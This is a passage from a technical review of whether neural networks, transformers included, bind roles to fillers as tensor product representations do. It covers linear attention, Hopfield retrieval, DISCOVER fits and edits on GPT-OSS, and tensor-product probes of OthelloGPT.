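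Standard transformers may also be catching up. They already matched or beat the tree machine on new templates, and the TP-Transformer's lead at equal size was about one point. The designers compared only networks trained from scratch, because they wanted to test architectures rather than the effects of pretraining on large amounts of text. They also cite a 2022 study in which pretrained language models didn't generalize consistently to new words and structures. Those models are several generations old, and the performance of a machine with one million weights is weak evidence of what binding would add to a model with billions.

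The clearest failures occur where a network has to decide what to bind or which operation to use. The tree machine scored only 3 percent on the SCAN test that puts familiar words in very different combinations, which is close to a direct test of systematicity. NQG, a system that induces a grammar from the examples, scored 100 percent on that test but 0 percent on new templates. Soulos and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer still chooses the tree machine's operations and can introduce its own weaknesses.

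Similarly, the image network in the puzzle solver by Hersche and colleagues could not identify objects whose combination of attributes was missing from the training set, even though the dictionary contained a vector for each combination. The product vector for a new combination is unrelated to those for familiar ones, so the network could not generalize to it from the training examples. Adding the attribute vectors to the product raised accuracy on new combinations to as much as 72 percent.

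## Whether attention is a binding operation

The designers of the TP-Transformer gave each head a role vector because they doubted that ordinary attention could keep roles apart cleanly. Other researchers argue that ordinary attention is already a form of binding. Their argument has four premises:

1. Without its softmax, an attention head gives the same output as a memory that adds up the outer products of values and keys and multiplies the sum by the query.
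2. Such a memory is a tensor product representation, with keys as roles and values as fillers.
3. The softmax makes retrieval sharper but doesn't change what kind of operation it is.
4. In trained models, keys encode roles such as "subject", values encode the fillers, and the residual stream holds the sum of the bound pairs.

Algebra proves the premises about attention without a softmax. The premise about the softmax is only partly right, and only experiments can settle the premise about trained models.

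### Attention as a sum of outer products

A head without a softmax multiplies each value by the dot product of its key with the query, then adds up the results. Since v(k·q) equals (v ⊗ k)q, the query can move outside the sum:

y = Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ·q) = (Σⱼ vⱼ ⊗ kⱼ) q = Wq

*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) builds on this identity. A model can discard the keys and values and keep only the table W, to which each new token adds v ⊗ k. W stays the same size however long the text is, whereas standard attention stores another key and value for every token. Schmidhuber had trained networks with such memories in the early 1990s and called their contents fast weights, because they change with every input.

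For example, let the values be "cats" = (1, 2) and "dogs" = (3, −1), with the keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8).

| | First row of the table | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| cats ⊗ k₁ | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| dogs ⊗ k₂ | 1.8, 2.4 | −0.6, −0.8 |
| W | 2.8, 2.4 | 1.4, −0.8 |

The query (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with k₁ and 0 with k₂, so the head returns 1 × cats + 0 × dogs. Multiplying W by the query gives the same answer, (2.8 − 1.8, 1.4 + 0.6) = (1, 2). This query is the exact unbinding vector for k₁. Using k₁ as the query is self-addressing unbinding and returns cats + 0.6 × dogs. Since a model learns separate matrices for queries and keys, training could in principle find queries that unbind exactly.

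Schlag and colleagues write that Smolensky's roles and fillers "directly translate into keys and values", but they note that the designer of a TPR knows the structure in advance, while the network has to learn all the vectors. Working versions of this method, called linear attention, also pass keys and queries through a function φ that makes their components positive. The memory keeps the same form, with φ(k) in place of k.

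It also has the same limit. Exact unbinding fails once there are more pairs than key components. When Schlag's team trained models to recall random pairs using keys with 64 components, errors began at about 60 pairs. Choosing a φ that lengthened the keys to 128, 256 or 384 components raised the limit accordingly. Softmax attention outperformed all these versions, although it had difficulty converging fully with more than 500 pairs.

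### Overwriting an old value

A plain sum can't replace anything. Suppose a later token stores "birds" under k₂. The query k₂ then returns 0.6 × cats + dogs + birds, with the outdated "dogs" at full strength. Schlag and colleagues therefore have the model look up what W already returns for the key, and write only the difference:

W ← W + β(v − Wk) ⊗ k

The network computes β, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. β determines how much of the old value the new one replaces. This delta rule is the Widrow–Hoff learning rule that Smolensky discussed, applied once per token.

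With β = 1 and a key of length 1, k₂ now returns exactly "birds", and "dogs" is gone from the table. Because the keys overlap, erasing at k₂ has also weakened "cats", and the query k₁ returns 0.64 × cats + 0.6 × birds. The query (1, −0.75) still returns exactly "cats" because it is perpendicular to k₂, so writes at k₂ don't affect it.

Schlag's team tested the rule on language modelling with Wikipedia articles. The table gives perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. In the last column, the models carried their memory from one stretch of text to the next.

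| Model | Small | Medium | Medium, memory never reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax transformer | 34.1 | 29.6 | – |
| Linear attention, plain sum | 38.3 | 33.0 | over 260 |
| Linear attention, delta rule | 35.5 | 31.5 | 29.4 |

The plain sum's collapse in the last column is what the capacity theory predicts for a sum that never stops growing.

Several newer architectures differ mainly in how they update W, as Irie and Gershman (2025) show in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*. RetNet multiplies W by a constant below 1 at every step, like the forgetting memory that Frady and colleagues analysed. Mamba2 computes this factor from the input, and Gated DeltaNet combines such a factor with the delta rule. Kimi Delta Attention lets each component of the keys fade at its own rate, according to *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026). Kimi (2026) built Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8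 trillion parameters, on this mechanism. So at least one very large language model contains an outer-product memory by design, regardless of what its keys have learned to encode.

The way a model erases old content can affect whether it trains stably. Gated DeltaNet-2 looks up the old content with a reweighted copy of the key but subtracts it along the original key. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2* that this mismatch can make the table grow even when the model writes nothing new. With texts of 64,000 tokens, numerical overflow ended three of their eight pretraining runs. Their fix weights the key the same way in both steps and adds a second, limited path for writing. The revised model trained stably, and its average score on a retrieval benchmark with 128,000-token texts was 6.8 points higher.

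### What the softmax changes

Standard attention keeps each key and value in its own column, like the separate slots that Smolensky treated as a special case of the tensor product. It never forms the sum W, so the stored pairs can't interfere with one another. The values mix only when the head adds them up for its output.

The amount of mixing depends on the softmax. In the example, the query k₁ scores 1 with its own key and 0.6 with k₂. Without the usual scaling, the softmax converts these scores into weights of 0.60 for "cats" and 0.40 for "dogs". If the query is ten times as long, the scores are 10 and 6, and "cats" gets 98 percent of the weight. In linear attention, the longer query multiplies both terms by ten, so "dogs" stays at 0.6 times the strength of "cats". Irie and Gershman point out that without the softmax, even an endlessly growing store of separate pairs would be no more powerful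 than the fixed table W.

In *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) connect this kind of retrieval to Hopfield networks. They store patterns as the columns of a matrix X and repeatedly update a state ξ:

ξ ← X softmax(β Xᵀξ)

No update raises the network's energy, which is

E = −(1/β) ln Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ·ξ) + ½ ξ·ξ + a constant

If the patterns are a head's keys, the state is its query, and β is 1/√d, where d is the number of components in a key, one update computes the head's attention weights and uses them to average the keys. Another matrix turns the averaged keys into averaged values. A transformer instead computes values directly from the tokens' streams, so its values need not be a function of its keys. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) therefore limits the exact match to a single head whose projection matrices are identity matrices.

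The same update appears in the softmax version of the resonator, where X is a codebook and the update cleans up a noisy estimate. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that when one pattern matches much better than the others, a single update comes very close to that pattern, with an error that shrinks exponentially as the gap in match widens. They also prove that the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with the dimension. For the two small cases they work out, though, their formula guarantees only about 7 patterns in 20 dimensions and 11 in 75.

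VSA clean-up searches a permanent list of symbols and returns the closest one, whereas an attention head searches the keys in the current text and returns the value that goes with the best key. Attention can also blend patterns. If several are similar, the update settles near their average, and if none stands out, it settles near the average of all of them. Ramsauer's team found that heads in the first layers of trained transformers mostly average over everything, while heads in higher layers average over subsets. Most of these heads are therefore closer to bundling than to clean-up.

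### Keys as roles and the residual stream as their sum

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, claims that attention in trained transformers is a binding operation. On this view, keys represent roles such as subject or premise, values represent the fillers, queries specify which role's filler to retrieve, and the residual stream adds up the bound pairs. A model that confuses two variables would then have the same crosstalk as an overloaded VSA.

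| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Attention without a softmax reads a sum of value–key outer products | identity |
| This sum has the form of a TPR | identity, whatever the keys and values encode |
| Softmax attention is a modern Hopfield update | identity for the weights; the values are an addition |
| The residual stream is a sum | identity in a standard transformer |
| The terms of that sum are bound pairs | analogy |
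| Keys encode roles and values encode fillers | hypothesis about trained models |

The bound pairs are difficult to account for because a head outputs a weighted sum of values. The keys determine the weights but aren't part of the output, so the head adds a retrieved filler to the residual stream with no role attached. The head's output matrix could supply the role. If one head finds subjects and another finds objects, each multiplies what it retrieves by its own matrix, which is the matrix binding of Gallant and Okaywe with the head as the role. But every head multiplies by a matrix, whether or not that matrix works as a role. Nor do all models simply sum their layer outputs. Kimi reports that Kimi K3 retrieves selectively from earlier layers instead of accumulating their outputs uniformly.

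Position is a better case for binding. Many models use rotary encodings, which rotate pairs of query and key components by angles proportional to the token's position. This is closer to binding in FHRR than to a VSA permutation, which is Dhayalkar's comparison. If each pair is read as a complex number, the rotation adds to its angle, and FHRR also binds by adding angles. However, the model uses these position-bound keys only to compute scores and never adds them into one vector.

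Dhayalkar acknowledges that attention approximates unbinding, and that the match is best when keys are nearly perpendicular, attention is concentrated on few tokens and vectors have consistent lengths. These conditions also make attention hard to distinguish from ordinary lookup, because a head that puts all its weight on one token copies that token's value, as any lookup table would.

The paper contains no experiments. It draws on earlier findings that some heads specialise in syntax or position, which are compatible with the thesis but don't show that the same filler can be recovered from different roles. Correct reasoning and errors don't test the thesis either, because it attributes correct reasoning to clean binding and errors to interference. The measurements Dhayalkar proposes are more useful. One is to add increasing numbers of artificial role–filler pairs to a model's internal vectors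 and check whether recovery declines as it does in a VSA. Studies of how language models track entities come closer to such a test.

### Looking for VSA operations in GPT-2's weights

In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024), Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues looked for evidence in the weights of GPT-2 small. They treated each token's learned vector as a symbol, addition as bundling, and multiplication by a matrix as binding.

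They first checked whether the vectors that make up the model's matrices are nearly perpendicular to one another, and found that they are for the token vectors, the attention matrices and the output matrices of the feed-forward layers. VSA operations require this, but it is weak evidence of them, because random high-dimensional vectors are also nearly perpendicular. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine of only about 0.04.

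The main experiment concerns neurons in the feed-forward layers. A neuron takes the dot product of its input weights with the stream and responds if the result is high enough. If its weights are the sum of several token vectors, it responds to any of those tokens. For each neuron in the first layer, Knittel and colleagues built such a sum one token vector at a time, adding a vector only if it brought the sum closer to the neuron's weights. They gave every vector the same strength, since a weighted sum of enough vectors can reproduce any vector.

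When the sums could also include vectors that attention heads write to the stream, their cosine with the weights was at least 0.5 for more than 80 percent of first-layer neurons and at least 0.3 for more than 95 percent. One neuron matched a list of mostly male first names with a cosine of 0.69, and another matched words related to maintaining something with a cosine of 0.73. For later layers, the team also allowed vectors that earlier neurons write, and 30 to 50 percent of neurons in the middle layers then reached a cosine of 0.3.

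These figures are less impressive than they sound. A cosine of 0.5 accounts for 25 percent of the squared length of a neuron's weights, and a cosine of 0.3 for only 9 percent. Chance could also produce a good match, because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens to choose from. If the token vectors were random, the 40 closest to an arbitrary target would each have a cosine of about 0.12 with it, and their sum would have a cosine of about 0.6. In GPT-2, related words have similar vectors, so the true chance level may be quite different. Knittel's team reports no comparison with random targets, so it is hard to say how much of the match reflects what GPT-2 learned.

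The word lists are better evidence, because they make sense and Neuronpedia, a website that describes neurons, also identifies the 0.69 neuron as responding to first names. A few matches between layers are too close to be accidental. One neuron in the second layer has a cosine of 0.91 with a combination of just two neurons from the layer before, and it responds when both are inactive.

The team reports one causal intervention. They used the weights to trace a path by which words such as "bring" and "relating" make "to" a more likely next word. Switching off a neuron on this path lowered the score for "to" after "In relation" but not after "I was listening".

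These findings support bundling, in which neurons read and write sums of nearly perpendicular vectors, but they provide little evidence about binding. Matrix multiplication is standard in neural networks, so counting it as binding would make the claim that GPT-2 uses binding true almost by definition. The experiments don't test whether GPT-2 represents "cats" with one vector as a subject and another as an object, or whether the rule relating those two vectors also works for "dogs". Knittel and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say that newer models need testing.

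### A transformer programmed by hand

Smolensky returned to the question with Fernandez and other colleagues in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024). They wrote a symbolic program and converted it into the weights of a transformer, rather than examining a trained model.

The task is to infer a template from one example and apply it to new input. The example might turn "the program was translated by a compiler" into "translated (a compiler, the program)". Given "my big dog was chased by a small black cat", the network should then produce "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". Other prompts consist entirely of random symbols, so knowledge of English or logic can't help. The network has to work out which stretches of symbols, of whatever length, fill which places in the template, and then put the new stretches in the right order.

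The program is a production system, a list of rules that each have a condition and an action. A condition can only check whether certain variables have certain values, and an action can only write values into variables. The system goes through the rules in order and repeats them until it is finished. One set of rules parses the prompt and another generates the answer.

A compiler translates these rules into instructions for an abstract machine that works with symbolic queries, keys and values. A second translation produces the numerical matrices of a transformer with discrete attention. The network is not trained, so its designers know what every connection does. A shorter paper, *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing in Transformers*, reports that the network performs the task perfectly. Smolensky and colleagues also prove that the programming language is Turing-universal, meaning it can express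 any computation.

The construction is evidence against the old claim that neural networks are unsuited to systematic symbol processing, at least for a slightly modified transformer. It represents a variable and its value as a role and its filler, and applies the same rules to any filler.

It doesn't follow that language models work this way. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them, and very different weights can produce the same answers. Universality doesn't show how they work either, since a system that can run any program can also run one that solves the task without these variables. In the published version, Smolensky and colleagues note that the work "addresses computability, and not learnability". They set aside how training produces this ability and how existing models carry out the task, partly because researchers had few hypotheses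 precise enough to test. The program provides some by specifying which variables a network would need to keep and when it would have to update them.

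## Replacing a model's hidden states with role-filler formulas

Smolensky's team programmed their transformer by hand, so they knew which variables it kept. For a trained model, any account of its variables is a hypothesis. Smolensky and colleagues describe a method called DISCOVER that tests such a hypothesis by replacing the model's internal vectors with vectors computed from a tensor product formula, then checking whether the model still gives the right answers. McCoy and colleagues applied DISCOVER to language models in August 2026 and concluded that standard networks learn tensor product representations without being designed to.

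### Fitting a formula to a frozen network

Suppose a small network has learned to reverse lists of up to six letters. One half, the encoder, turns Q M Z into a vector of 64 numbers. The other half, the decoder, turns that vector into Z M Q. The vector must therefore contain both the letters and their order. DISCOVER tests a hypothesis about how it does so in four steps:

1. Choose a rule that gives every letter a role. If roles count from the left, the pairs are Q-first, M-second and Z-third.
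2. Give each letter and each role a vector of 20 numbers, and compute W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b for every list. The matrix W compresses the 400 products into 64 numbers.
3. Adjust the letter vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the results are as close as possible to the encoder's vectors. The network itself stays frozen.
4. Give the decoder the formula's vectors for new lists, with no further training, and count how often its whole output is correct.

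The last step tests whether the formula captures what the decoder uses, because a formula could match most of the numbers in a vector and still miss the few that the decoder relies on.

*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. The networks processed lists of digits. The table shows how often the decoder was right when given the formula's vectors.

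| Task | Roles count from the left | From the right | From both ends | Same role for every digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the list | 87% | 11% | 99% | 0% |
| Reverse it | 6% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Alternate between its two ends | 27% | 18% | 99% | 0% |
| Sort it | 90% | 90% | 92% | 89% |

The method can fail, for understandable reasons. A network that sorts digits doesn't need their original order, so a formula that ignores order works almost as well as any other.

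In 2026, McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with letters and four architectures, including two kinds of transformer. For copying, reversing and alternating, roles that give a letter's position from both ends had an average accuracy of at least 97 percent in every architecture. Roles that give a letter's two neighbours always did worse, although there are 729 of them and only 21 positional roles. More adjustable parameters therefore do not guarantee a better fit.

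### Seven models' vectors for a full stop

A transformer has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector of the full stop, the first token whose vector can depend on the whole sentence. They took it from five layers of each of seven open models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b.

A language model doesn't normally reconstruct a sentence from the vector at its full stop, so the team trained a separate decoder to do this for each layer. From the models' own vectors, the decoders perfectly reconstructed every sentence of the type "The spy helped the poet". They also perfectly reconstructed typically more than 85 percent of lists of three to five nouns, and more than half of longer sentences with varied syntax.

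The team then gave these decoders the formula's vectors. With the roles "subject", "verb" and "object", the decoders again recovered every short sentence. For lists, roles based on an item's position from both ends worked about as well as the original vectors. For the longer sentences, the same kind of roles often worked much better than the originals. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, for example, accuracy rose from 71 to 96 percent.

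Roles defined by a word's place in the parse tree did considerably worse on the longer sentences. They still did worse when the team trained new decoders to output a parse instead of the sentence. The full stop therefore seems to store mainly word order.

McCoy's team acknowledges that these tests don't show whether the language models use the structure that the decoders read, because the decoders are not part of the models.

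The formula also leaves much of the variance in the vectors unexplained. Zhang and McCoy fitted it to the vectors at the full stops of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". It accounted for more than 90 percent of the variance in three models built to produce sentence vectors, but for the three language models they report only that it exceeded 60 percent. Only the subject, verb and object change in these sentences, so any variance left unexplained by the best possible sum of one contribution from each must depend on particular combinations of words.

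### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

To test what a language model itself uses, McCoy and colleagues replaced vectors inside GPT-OSS-20b with vectors computed from a role-filler formula, then let the model produce the answer. The six tasks were arithmetic such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting what a few lines of Python return, and rewriting English sentences as passives, in the present tense or as questions. Each prompt began with the same instructions or worked examples every time. The team left the vectors for that part unchanged and replaced those of all later tokens in the prompt, at all 25 layers, so the model's only information about the new problem came from the formula.

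The best role scheme assumes that each token's vector contains the token itself and all earlier tokens of the problem. A role specifies the position of the stored word and the position of the token whose vector stores it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector of "helped" is the sum of three role-filler pairs. "The" has the role "subject determiner, stored at the verb", "spy" has "subject noun, stored at the verb", and "helped" has "verb, stored at the verb".

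With this scheme, GPT-OSS performed almost as well as with its own vectors. The largest average loss was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector contains only its own token did worse, which suggests that GPT-OSS combines several pairs in one vector.

On the language tasks, roles defined by position counted from both ends of the sequence did almost as well as the best scheme. The best scheme had more roles in five of the six tasks, which could have helped it, but on syllogisms it did better with fewer roles (1,772 against 1,956).

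Because the formula adds a separate contribution for each word, no linear readout of its vectors can return the product of two numbers. The same limit prevents a linear readout from separating ax and by from ay and bx. When the formula's vectors replace its hidden states, GPT-OSS therefore has to multiply at the tokens that follow the prompt. The experiment is evidence about how the model can store a problem, but it provides little evidence about how the model solves one.

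### Moving an adjective

If a vector is a sum of role-filler pairs, researchers should be able to change one pair and leave the rest alone. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) introduced such edits under the name "constituent surgery" in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*. They used a recurrent network that translated SCAN commands into actions. They took its vector for "jump opposite left", subtracted the contribution of "opposite" and added that of "around". The decoder then produced the actions for "jump around left".

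McCoy and colleagues used the same method to move words to new positions in GPT-OSS. Suppose the model has to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. Let f be the fitted vector for "polite". Let r_o be the role of an adjective that describes the object, as stored at the full stop, and r_s the corresponding role for the subject. The edit changes the full stop's vector h to

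h′ = h − W(f ⊗ r_o) + W(f ⊗ r_s) = h + W(f ⊗ (r_s − r_o))

The constant b drops out because it is the same before and after the edit. The edit doesn't change the other words' contributions or anything in h that the formula failed to capture. The team makes the corresponding changes to every other vector that, according to the hypothesis, depends on the position of "polite". If GPT-OSS uses these pairs, it should now answer "The polite economists stop the tourists". These edits succeeded 98 percent of the time.

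The team tried 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the average success rate was 90.3 percent.

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change a number, such as the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 | 97.8% |
| Change which Python function the code calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

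The team also tried editing only the vectors of the affected words. This was usually enough to replace one word with another, but worked much less well for moving a word. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word itself and to spread information about structure over many tokens.

An edit that moves an adjective might change only the word's position, not its grammatical role. To check, the team compared pairs of edits that move a word the same distance but change its role in different ways. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" from fifth to eighth place attaches it to the object, "librarian". In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move takes it from the object to the prepositional phrase. If only position mattered, the two edits would be interchangeable.

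The edits for different kinds of sentence were mostly not interchangeable. In the clearest comparison, each edit always worked on its own kind of sentence and never on the other. In the least clear comparison, which involved relative clauses, the matching edits worked 98 and 100 percent of the time and the mismatched ones 39 and 61 percent. Grammatical position clearly matters in these edits, though word order may still contribute to some of them.

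Zhang and McCoy compared such edits with activation patching, in which researchers copy a vector from one run of a model into another. Each prompt ended with an unfinished passive sentence, which the model had to complete with the subject of an earlier active sentence. Changing the subject with the formula had almost exactly the same effect as copying the vector, at every layer and token they tested. The correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.9998 in each of three language models.

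### Withholding pairs from the fit

A model could pass all the tests so far even if it used an unrelated vector for each role-filler pair, like the separate codes for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. Subtracting the code for "polite" in one role and adding the code for "polite" in the other would move the adjective just as well, although no rule connects the two codes.

The formula can also fit such a model by using W as a lookup table. If each filler and each role is a vector with a single 1 in its own position, the outer product of each filler-role pair also has a single 1 in a unique position, and W can map that position to any vector.

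McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some filler-role pairs from the fit. For example, the fit might include "scientist" as an object and other nouns as subjects, but never "scientist" as a subject. If the model combines fillers and roles by a common rule, fitting the formula to the other pairs can recover that rule, which then gives the missing vector, but if each pair has an unrelated vector, the other pairs contain no information about the missing one.

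The team compared the results with a generous estimate of what is possible without a common rule. Suppose a list is A M C D Q W, and the fit never included A in first place, C in third or D in fourth. The decoder can place M, Q and W. Even if it is given the other three letters, it can only order them at random, and one of the 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders is right. With n withheld letter-position pairs, the chance of a correct answer is 1/n!, which is 50 percent for two pairs, 17 percent for three and 0.8 percent for five. For one pair it is 100 percent, so the test is informative only with two or more.

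To check the method, the team built two encoders with random weights and trained a decoder for each. One encoder used a tensor product, and the other assigned an unrelated vector to each role-filler pair. DISCOVER fitted both encoders well when trained on all the pairs. When some pairs were withheld, it succeeded on the tensor-product encoder and failed completely on the other. Withheld pairs are therefore needed to detect binding, because DISCOVER can fit familiar pairs well even when the encoder doesn't bind.

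The fit often did not find a common rule without a penalty, so the team added one that pushes entire components of the filler and role vectors to zero. Different fillers then have to share the remaining components, which makes a lookup table harder to build. In preliminary tests of the full-stop vectors from three language models, accuracy with five withheld pairs was 0 percent without the penalty and 86 to 90 percent with it. The table shows the corresponding results for GPT-OSS with two withheld pairs, where guessing the order would give 50 percent.

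| Task | Without the penalty | With the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8% | 43% |
| Syllogisms | 79% | 94% |
| Python | 93% | 100% |
| Each of the three language tasks | 100% | 100% |

These figures come from the pairs that the team used to set the penalty strength. The final tests used other pairs and led to the same conclusion. With larger numbers of withheld pairs, accuracy was well above chance in every task except arithmetic. The full-stop vectors of all seven models also passed, apart from some in the first layer.

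Arithmetic is the exception, and it shows why the test is necessary. The formula lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy by less than three points and edits worked nearly 98 percent of the time, yet there is no evidence of a common rule. This is possibly because there are only ten digits and the team withheld three from each position, which leaves few examples to learn from. GPT-OSS might also encode a number differently depending on its place in the calculation.

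For the other tasks, the results are good evidence that the vectors combine roles and fillers systematically. They address whether the rule that relates two roles for one word also holds for other words, which the study of GPT-2's weights did not test.

### What a good fit leaves open

Researchers have to supply the roles, and a fit can succeed with roles more detailed than the model's own. If a network encodes only each item's position from the left, roles that give positions from both ends would still fit perfectly, because the extra information could go unused. McCoy and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out how models represent structure, so they chose tasks whose structure is fairly clear. They don't claim to have identified the exact roles.

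Researchers can also train a second network to find the roles. Soulos and colleagues trained one to assign up to 50 roles to the words of SCAN commands while fitting the formula. With the learned roles, the formula preserved 94.83 percent of the original network's correct outputs, compared with 44 percent for the best hand-written scheme. People could interpret many of the learned roles. For example, one occurred only with the word "and", and another marked the last word before "after". A poor fit may therefore mean only that researchers guessed the wrong roles.

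The restriction to artificial tasks is more serious. McCoy's team generated all the sentences from templates or small grammars, and a short conventional program could solve every task perfectly. Most of the templates for the tests with withheld pairs were even more rigid. A sum of separate contributions may be less able to capture ordinary language, which contains idioms, ambiguity and words whose meanings depend on their neighbours.

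Earlier results give some reason for caution. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to four sentence encoders, using descriptions of everyday scenes. On most measures, giving every word the same role worked nearly as well as any other scheme. They suggested that the encoders' training tasks required little knowledge of structure, as with the network that sorted digits. Predicting the next word does require it, so language models may well differ, but nobody has shown that the formula fits them on ordinary text.

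We also can't tell from a good fit which VSA a model resembles, since the common binding operations are all compressed tensor products and the fitted W can reproduce any of them. McCoy and colleagues accept this, because they hypothesize only that the model multiplies roles by fillers in some way and adds up the results, as all these schemes do.

The fit also doesn't explain how the model builds its vectors. A standard transformer has no component that computes tensor products. McCoy's team acknowledges this gap and suggests that the link between linear attention and tensor products might help explain the process. So far, there is much stronger evidence that the residual stream contains something like bound pairs than that attention does the binding.

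### Approximately symbolic

These findings bear on the dispute that Fodor and Pylyshyn started. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) write in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that some of the strongest evidence for symbols in the mind has been people's ability to combine ideas, produce novelty and learn quickly. Neural networks now do these things too. Eliminativists conclude that theories of the mind do not need symbols. Implementationalists, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can succeed at such tasks only by implementing a symbol system.

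McCoy and colleagues favour a third view, limitivism, which Smolensky proposed in 1988. It holds that networks approach a symbol system in some limit but only approximate one in practice. Against eliminativism, they argue that the networks contain symbolic structure and editing it changes behaviour. Against implementationalism, they point out that about one edit in ten fails, which would not happen if GPT-OSS processed its internal symbols exactly as a symbol system does.

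Their other argument concerns the decoders that did better with the formula's vectors than with the real ones. Because these decoders were trained on the real vectors, they must have learned to rely on a structure that the real vectors only approximate and the formula reproduces exactly.

The results behind both arguments have alternative explanations. An edit may fail because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles, even if the model's own symbols are exact. The formula is built directly from the correct words and roles, so it can restore a word that the full stop's vector has lost. The improvement from 71 to 96 percent shows that the decoder can read the formula's format, but part of the gain may come from this extra information.

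Limitivism would be easier to test if McCoy's team specified the limit, but they leave open whether networks become more symbolic with more training, larger size, higher numerical precision or less noise. They also suggest that the departures from exact symbols may be useful, because language requires fuzzy statistical judgements as well as rules.

### Compositional vectors without compositional generalization

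Many studies have found that networks have trouble with new combinations of fillers and roles, which should not happen if they combine the two systematically. In one study that McCoy and colleagues describe, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks trained on sentences in which "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object.

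McCoy's team suggests that a network may develop systematic vectors only for the combinations it has encountered. Their example is word2vec, an older method that learns one vector for each word and stores them in a lookup table. In its vectors, king − man + woman is close to "queen", although later work has questioned how well such sums hold. But if the training text had never contained "queen", training would not have moved its vector to the right place, however regular the other vectors were.

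This explanation is compatible with the results on withheld pairs, because the team withheld those pairs only when fitting the formula, and the models could have learned them in training. The tests show that a formula can predict the vector a model has learned for a pair, but not that the model would produce the predicted vector for a pair it had never encountered.

The comparison with word2vec is limited because a transformer computes its vectors with weights that all words share. A more direct test would withhold a pair from a network's own training and compare the vector the network produces for that pair with the formula's prediction. If the two differed, the network would have failed to build the right representation. If they matched but the output was still wrong, later layers would be using the representation incorrectly.

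## Probes that look for roles and fillers

DISCOVER computes a model's hidden vectors from roles and fillers, whereas a probe starts from a hidden vector and recovers what it contains. The weights of an ordinary linear probe for "cats as subject" need not be related to those of the probe for "cats as object". Researchers can instead build a probe out of separate role and filler vectors, or train one to output a hypervector. In either case, some of the structure they find may come from the probe rather than the model.

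### Othello squares as roles

OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on 20 million transcripts of the board game Othello. It learned to predict legal next moves from earlier ones such as "D3, E3", without any information about a board. Linear probes can read the whole board from its 512-component hidden vectors with 99 percent accuracy. They use 192 directions, three for each of the 64 squares, because a square can be empty, hold a piece belonging to the player whose turn it is, or hold an opponent's piece.

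Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, treated the squares as roles and the three states, which they call colours, as fillers. Their probe uses a linear map M to turn a hidden vector h into a small table B = M(h). The score for colour c on square s is then

ℓ(s, c) = r_s · (B f_c)

and a softmax turns the three scores for each square into probabilities. Training sets the map M, the 64 square vectors r_s and the three colour vectors f_c. With 52 components for each square and two for each colour, this probe also reached 99 percent accuracy. It has 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes.

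The real saving is smaller because each square needs two directions instead of three. Adding the same number to all three scores doesn't change the softmax. Linear probes without this redundancy would have 65,536 weights, and the tensor-product probe has only 14 percent fewer.

### Full-size and compressed probes

If the square vectors have 64 components, the probe can reproduce any set of linear probes. Let r_s have a 1 in position s and 0 elsewhere, and let the colour vectors be (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The three scores for square s are then 0 and the two entries in row s of B. Since M can make each entry any linear function of h, every square gets its own independent probe, even if the squares have nothing in common. Lee and colleagues found that the directions in their full-size probe were almost identical to those of separately trained linear probes. A version with eight components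 for each row of the board and eight for each column is also full-size, because 8 × 8 = 64.

With 52 components, at least twelve of the square vectors must be weighted sums of the others. This restricts the probe, because its direction for a given colour on square s depends linearly on r_s. If the vector for D3 were the sum of those for D2 and D4, the direction for "D3 is empty" would be the sum of the directions for "D2 is empty" and "D4 is empty", and the same would hold for the other two colours. Independent linear probes aren't restricted in this way, so only a compressed probe can provide evidence of shared structure.

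Lee's team compared this with the singular value decomposition, a compression that ignores the difference between squares and colours. It finds the closest approximation to a matrix at a given rank, and the team applied it to the 192 linear directions. With as many weights as the compressed probe, the approximation was only 85 percent accurate, and it needed about 50 percent more weights to reach 99 percent. But at equal size it has 80 independent directions, while the tensor-product probe can have 104. The team also trained the tensor-product probe for accuracy, whereas the decomposition only keeps the weights close to their original values.

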